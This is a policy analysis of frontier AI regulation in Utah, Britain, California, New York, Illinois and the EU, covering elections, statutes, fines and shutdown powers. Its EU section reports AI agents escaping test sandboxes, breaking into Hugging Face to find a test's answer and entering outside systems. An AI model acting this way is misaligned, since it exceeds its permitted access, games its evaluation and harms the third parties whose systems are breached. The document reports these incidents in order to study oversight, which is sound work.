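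A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill then failed in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). It might have failed anyway, but the letter gave Republican senators a strong reason to drop it. They had little to gain by defying a president of their own party over an issue few of their voters ranked highly.

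On 23 June, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result shows that a Republican could oppose the White House on AI and still win a Republican primary easily. It was not a referendum on HB 286, since Fiefia had also passed a popular-sounding law letting people move their data between social media services, and voters may have had local reasons to replace McCay. Fiefia will now have one of 29 votes in the state Senate, where the bill died, but his win does not require any AI company to publish a safety plan in Utah.

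### Britain's promised law

The United Kingdom is a harder test of the theory because a British government with a majority can usually pass its bills. Labour won a large majority in 2024 after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Bird & Bird, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). In that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative program, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Twenty months later there was no bill and no consultation (Computer Weekly, *The upcoming King’s Speech*). The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill either (Mondaq, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026).

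City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cites a YouGov poll in which 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI. But ministers also wanted Britain to attract technology companies, and delay did them little political harm. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI was largely a side issue for his government, according to a Financial Times account in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. This fits Culpepper's theory better than explanations based on campaign money or legislative deadlock.

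At the Labour Party conference in late September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that a technology lawyer, John Buyers, considered this an overstatement. Developers can license the material they use, and those who copy without permission generally face lawsuits from its owners rather than a ban on training. Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety law because training can happen abroad. Getty Images had to drop part of its case against Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain.

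Pressure rose during the autumn after several AI agents broke into outside systems. The UK's AI minister, Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged it unlikely to get far without government support.

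In mid-October, the British government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, the government would no longer depend entirely on the companies' goodwill to examine their models. The power would be harder to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Britain.

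Burnham used stronger language on 30 November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning letter from the government's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes him telling a parliamentary committee that it was "unbelievable" how fast the salience of AI had grown since he took office. He created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement in 2027. But he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered to help them with independent testing. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions no bill on frontier AI, more than two years after the election that was supposed to lead to one.

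### The super PACs in the 2026 midterms

In the United States, the AI industry and its critics also tried to influence who would write the laws. Much of their money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest on the industry's side, received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its nonprofit arm opposes state AI rules and wants federal law to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Anthropic and other advocates of stricter rules supported Public First, the main group on the other side.

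| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, which noted that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The win rates are weak evidence of the group's influence because it supported many candidates in safe seats. If a group backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each had a 40% chance, it should expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its money had no effect.

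Access is a safer reason to spend on likely winners, since a grateful member of Congress may take a donor's call. But a candidate may still oppose the policies a donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favor of state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are little known. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that put the networks' combined spending on primaries at $50.7 million by late October. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

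The best-known fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First reportedly spent $15 million for him. Scripps News reports that Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat. Leading the Future's advertisements may have hurt him, but money alone cannot easily explain the result when his side had nearly twice as much spending. The $8 million may still worry other legislators, because a state senator considering an AI bill could be deterred by the prospect of a much harder next campaign, even if she doesn't expect the spending to end her career.

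After Bores's defeat, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the industry's attack on him that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. Employees can therefore influence a company themselves, because it needs their work. In this case they changed an executive's political donations, which is quite different from changing how OpenAI tests a model.

A super PAC linked to Leading the Future helped spend $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, in the final weeks of the campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. NDTV Profit puts the figure at $4.1 million. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws.

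### In defense of representatives

Some of this resistance to public opinion is healthy. James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 10* (1787) that elected representatives could "refine and enlarge the public views". Most people have never considered how many safe AI models a test might wrongly block, and a legislature that enacted every popular poll answer would produce vague and contradictory rules. A committee with time to question experts should sometimes reject what a majority says it wants.

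This defense works best when representatives have examined a proposal and can explain their decision. In Utah, the committee that considered HB 286 approved it without dissent. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence on AI safety and reached a position close to the public's. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and relied on companies' voluntary cooperation for testing. The ten gaps it identified included the lack of a statutory power to examine models and the lack of a power to halt their deployment. In both places, the representatives who had studied the subject wanted more regulation than the government would accept.

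The midterms also give supporters of the existing system an argument, but a weak one, because the Democratic landslide had several causes. Democrats who campaigned against the technology industry won in places where the party had struggled, and Miller and colleagues describe the result as a warning to politicians who side with AI companies. On this view, voters' lack of interest had protected the industry until they began to care. That may be partly true, especially in races where data centers were a local issue. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out.

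### From an election to a company's conduct

Even if AI had decided the election, the result would not have required any company to run an additional test. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat voted to override, that would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An industry that opposes a new law only has to block it at one of these stages.

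Democrats have not agreed on how to proceed, either. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier AI, to require more incident reporting and audits. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Doing so could produce a stronger House bill but make it harder to win the four Republican votes needed in the Senate.

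States have fewer of these obstacles. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

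## Writing duties into law: the California and New York statutes

Three states have turned the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California was first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and amended it in March 2026 to match most of California's wording. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois will not require frameworks until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

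In all three states the company writes its own safety rules, and the state can penalize it for breaking them.

### How a framework becomes a duty

The signed text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The words "comply with" matter most because a later section sets a civil penalty for a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a bill that the Illinois Senate passed, use the same words in both places.

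Suppose a company writes in its framework, "We will not release a model that crosses our biological weapons threshold until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards." If the company then releases such a model without that test, it breaks the law, even though no legislature voted to require outside tests. If the company had instead written that it "may ask an outside laboratory" to test the safeguards, it could skip the test without breaking the law.

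A company breaks the law if it departs from its framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious safety incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely believed it was following its framework could still owe a penalty for departing from it.

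Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The New York and Illinois laws expressly give individuals no right to sue under them over a breach. The penalty sections of the California and New York laws provide for fines but not for a court order to halt a release, although both laws leave remedies under other laws intact.

### Which companies and dangers the laws cover

The threshold of 10^26 computing operations for a frontier model includes operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and another 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. The company is a large frontier developer if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its parent and sister companies.

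The revenue test spares small firms, but it also spares a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors and sold almost nothing. Such a company must still publish basic information about each frontier model and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But it is not required to have a framework, and the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers. New York's original version would have handled this case better because its test was based on computing spending instead of revenue.

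The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a smaller model trained on the right data could design pathogens better than a larger, general one. California's legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but changing them would take another law.

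A catastrophic risk, in all three laws, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
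- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some serious harms. If criminals closely direct a model's attack on a hospital network, the second category does not seem to apply, because humans are overseeing it. A model that helps thousands of separate fraudsters steal $2 billion would probably not qualify either, since no single incident causes the loss. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could have found in public sources.

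### What a company must publish

A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. They include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures model weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. Unlike California, New York requires the description to be "in detail".

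When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The company may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure could endanger security, but it must explain the redactions where it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Under these requirements, the attorney general can act against a company whose framework omits a required subject, such as the security of model weights, but has no obvious way to act against one that covers the subject badly. For example, a framework could set a very high threshold for danger and still meet the requirement to describe how the company sets thresholds.

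New York also forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This is closer to registration than to licensing, since the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The more important addition may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements without waiting for the legislature.

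### The first dispute over a company's own words

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project said that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied any violation and called the framework's wording "ambiguous". In its safety report for the model, OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that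 autonomy.

To win a case, the attorney general would have to show that the framework required the safeguards regardless of autonomy, or that the model had long-range autonomy. The second would be hard to prove, because OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The first depends on how a court reads an unclear sentence that OpenAI wrote. Under SB 53, courts must interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which may help the state. But courts are often reluctant to fine someone for breaking an unclear rule, and if they take that view here, companies will have a reason to write unclear frameworks.

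The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not say whether it was investigating. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said a violation would be embarrassing because SB 53 requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

### How much the frameworks promise

Since the laws enforce whatever the frameworks contain, the quality of the frameworks largely determines how strict the laws are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it organizes its decisions. Companies scored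 between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower marks for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, while Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the task cannot fully explain the low scores.

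The scores need careful reading because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard and graded what companies had written rather than what they did. A company could score well by describing a bad process in detail. The researchers work at SaferAI, which, as they disclosed, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Their assessment of Anthropic predates the 2026 policy in which the company dropped its general promise to pause.

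For enforcement, the scores on individual criteria matter more than the overall scores. Ten of the twelve companies earned at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model, but all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept in terms that an outsider could check. An attorney general would therefore find it easier to prove that a company skipped a meeting or a report than that it took too great a risk.

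### The power to rewrite the framework

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a company can change its framework, but it must publish a materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither law requires advance notice or the state's approval, and neither forbids weakening the framework. By the five-part test, the duty to have a framework and follow it is therefore binding, but the company can revoke almost any particular promise in the framework.

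Companies have used this freedom. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold partly by whether AI was substantially accelerating research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version replaced the 2020–2024 rates with "historical rates" and dropped the number. A prosecutor could have gathered evidence on whether research had doubled in speed, but under the new wording would have to argue about what "substantially" means. xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outside teams test its safeguards. The final version said that xAI "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications.

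*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added many new commitments, and when those additions are counted as changes, just under half of all changes loosened a commitment.

Where companies explained their revisions, a reader could not clearly identify 64% of the material changes from the explanations. The figure falls to 30% if an explanation gets credit for mentioning the general type of commitment. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. Zhu used AI models for much of the coding and settled disputed cases without a second human coder, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

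SB 53 does little about this, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments. The list would take little effort to produce and would show when a company had weakened its commitments, though it would not prevent the company from doing so. New York's new office could probably require such a list under its existing powers.

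A company can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the framework's wording on updates closely follows SB 53. If only the compliance framework counts as the legal framework, the state cannot fine Anthropic for breaking promises it makes only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies revise their own rules, since a fixed statutory test might be obsolete within a year and a company that discovers a better one should not have to wait for a legislature. A law could keep most of that flexibility by letting companies strengthen their frameworks freely and requiring an outside body to approve any weakening, but none of the three states did this.

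### What the fines can deter

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's final caps are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois.

One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, which has revenue of $500 million. A leading developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in that much about every ten and a half minutes.

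Under the compliance condition, *p* × *S* ≥ *G*, such a fine can enforce duties that are cheap to meet. If a transparency report costs $200,000 in staff time, a company that cares only about money will publish it if the chance of being fined for not publishing is at least 20%. But, as in the earlier example, a single $1 million fine cannot outweigh a $100 million gain from releasing a model early.

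The total penalty could be larger if one decision produced many violations, but the statutes do not explain how to count them. Even if punishment were certain, it would take 100 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel a $100 million gain in California. In New York it would take 34, if every violation after the first carried the higher penalty for later violations. If the state punished only one such case in four, the numbers would rise to 400 and 134. From 2028, three states could each fine a company for the same departure from its framework, but the fines for a first violation would total only $3 million.

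The business judgment rule does not protect deliberate lawbreaking, so a board cannot safely treat the fine for violating these statutes as a fee for releasing a model early. This gives the statutes more force than their penalties suggest, particularly when a company's framework is clear. But a board can still amend the framework first and then release the model lawfully.

### From first bill to signature

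Earlier versions of these laws were tougher. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's original RAISE Act contained a similar ban on deployment.

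| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the model's computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, each later violation | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

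For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have capped fines at a percentage of the cost of the model's computing power. If that power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum in SB 53.

The loss of the ban matters more than the smaller fines. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, a court could have found that a release was too dangerous even if the company's framework allowed it. Under the final laws, the main question is whether the company followed its own framework.

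In his veto message, Newsom argued that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and warned that it could curtail innovation. The first objection also applies to SB 53, which covers only very large models, so he more likely signed it because its duties are lighter. A state working group on frontier AI had meanwhile recommended emphasizing transparency, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the group's report gave Senator Scott Wiener an opportunity to try again.

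SB 53 became weaker before it was signed. An earlier version required yearly independent audits, according to LegiPlex. A California State Assembly analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries to the state. Anthropic supported the bill.

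In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed a yearly independent audit among the requirements of New York's RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped the audit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the new revenue threshold and the 90% cut in penalties bring the law closer to California's.

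Uniformity is a good reason to give both states the same definitions and list of required documents, because a company can then write one framework instead of two. It does little to justify cutting the fines, since a company that complies pays none in either state, whatever the amounts. New York's lawmakers evidently did not always put uniformity first, since they also kept a much shorter deadline than California's for reporting serious incidents.

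Cost is also a stronger argument against some changes than others. An audit or a framework that cost $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer, and 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion. A ban on release could cost far more, and a mistaken risk assessment might keep a useful model from the public. Legislators could reasonably worry about those effects, but the higher fines and the audits would not have had them.

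Supporters of the compromise can point out that the vetoed bill bound nobody, while SB 53 gave California the power to sue over a broken safety promise. It also gave other states a law to build on. Illinois restored the yearly audit, beginning in 2028, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the state's main advance on the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and drew only five opposing votes in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few developers could afford to avoid them all.

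The auditors will check each company against its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes. They may find that a company skipped a test promised in its framework, but the Illinois Senate's text does not require them to judge whether the framework includes enough tests.

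## Giving a regulator power to test and stop a model

Supervision goes further than the Illinois audits. The state sets the standard, someone outside the company tests the model against it, and an authority can stop a model that fails. Suppose a company's framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can design a new biological weapon unaided. A disclosure law would let the company release a model that guides an amateur through making a known weapon, but a regulator with supervisory power could decide that the threshold was too high and block the release.

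The European Union has had most of these powers since 2 August 2026, though it has yet to halt a model. In California they are still a proposal. In a Carnegie Endowment survey this spring, about three-quarters of Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models (cited in Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

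### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The dangers it must consider include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until a year later.

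The act gives little detail on how to carry out the duties. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, under which it writes a safety framework, explains how much risk it will accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, but it must still show in some other way that it meets the duties.

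Under the code, as in California, each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk. The AI Office can reject that choice, but California's attorney general generally has to accept it.

When the AI Office suspects a problem, it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the tests raise serious concerns, the Commission can tell the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to provide information, give access or take these steps.

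If a company under scrutiny offers to take particular safety measures, the act also lets the Commission accept the offer and make it legally binding. If Anthropic had made its promise to pause in this way, it could not have withdrawn the promise on its own.

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once revenue passes €500 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. By the compliance condition, a fine of that size would outweigh a $100 million gain from an early release if the chance of punishment were more than one in fifteen.

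The real deterrent is smaller because $1.5 billion is the maximum fine, and the Commission must keep each fine in proportion to the violation. The maximum is also based on turnover in the previous financial year, which can be far below current sales at a fast-growing company. If that turnover had been $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, and the chance of punishment would have to be at least one in six to deter the violation. A company may worry more about the power to take its model off the European market than about the fine, since removal would stop the sales that made the violation worthwhile.

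### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have given the Commission a difficult first case. On 9 July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent found an unknown flaw in the test environment, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the solution to the test, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. A testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

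OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them. The AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

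The companies' best defense may be that the act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The lawmakers probably meant deliberate trials among real users, and neither company intended its test to reach the outside world. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who calls the act "product legislation" and sees no clear consensus on how it applies to models still in testing.

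Officials have offered at least three answers. The Commission told Soares that a company's duties cover a model from the start of its main training run until its retirement. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said more narrowly that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. People familiar with the planned investigations suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

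Under the narrower view, a company's duty to contain a model would, oddly, begin only after the model had got out. The Commission would also have to show an effect in Europe, and Hugging Face is an American company. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic which incidents affected European organizations.

The argument about risk assessment looks stronger, because the act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The duty to assess development risks would mean little if it began only at release. Both companies also already sell advanced models in Europe, so an exemption for work before a model reaches the market would be a weak defense if one of those models escaped during a test. A court could still decide that the exemption covers any model not yet on sale. The Commission would then have no power over a dangerous model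 while the company was testing it or using it internally.

Even if the argument succeeded, the Commission could not withdraw a model that has not entered the European market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggested that regulators could instead restrict internet access until the company fixes the safety problem. Such an order would address the cause of these incidents and cost a company much less than losing the European market.

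The Commission may have an easier case over a missing report, which is simpler to prove than a poor risk assessment. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. However, the incident happened before the Commission could impose fines.

### The auditor laws California signed in 2026

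On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls meet state AI law.

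Neither law makes a company hire an auditor. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), rules out any such requirement, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". One reason for a company to volunteer is that, if someone sues it over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

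California has started by regulating AI auditors because its repeated attempts to require audits failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several bills that lost their audit requirement or did not become law. Business groups had objected that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed standards or credentials. SB 813 and AB 1405 address much of that objection, but the register does not open until 2029, and a company could release many new models before then. This is presumably why Newsom ordered state agencies in September to speed up work on both laws.

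AB 1405 sets some useful rules on auditors' independence. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or to audit a company if a financial or business relationship would impair their judgment. Someone who was responsible for a system at an AI company must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before working for the company. The signed law forbids them to seek or accept a job there only during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

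The law also requires the auditor to give its report to the company, but not to the state, so an auditor could find a serious violation without the attorney general hearing of it.

### What the November report would add

In November, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it wrote in consultation with four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. Its recommendations have no legal force until the legislature enacts them, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on independent verification and "real shutdown authority", according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

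The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organizations would turn these into testing procedures and apply them during training, development and use. They would need enough access to the models to run the tests and would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings.

State officials could also order a company to shut down a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how the power would work:

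1. Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of the model.
2. They choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.
3. The order takes effect at once. The company can then challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it.
4. Officials lift the order when the immediate danger has passed, and the emergency services office investigates what happened.

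CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain the model itself. Developers of large systems would have to show in advance that they could shut them down. The vetoed SB 1047 had a similar requirement, but the new proposal would also let the state order a shutdown.

The report's most ambitious recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Each new model could then help build a more capable one, perhaps faster than people could test them. The recommendation would let the state cap the development and use of such systems, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

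Deciding what to cap will be hard, because "using AI to build AI" describes both an engineer who asks a model to correct some code and a company that lets thousands of agents design and run experiments by themselves. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but it would become looser as the agents learned to do more with the same amount. Requiring a person to approve each new training run would address the concern more directly, though a tired manager could approve every run without checking it. The disclosures should probably come first, because legislators do not yet know how much of their AI development the companies have automated.

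The table compares the EU's powers with California's present law and the proposal.

| | EU now | California now | California proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | The AI Act, with details in a voluntary code | Each company | The state |
| Who tests the model | The company, and the Commission if it chooses | The company | Licensed outside verifiers |
| Who can halt a model | The Commission, within the EU market | No state official under the AI safety laws | State officials, in an emergency |

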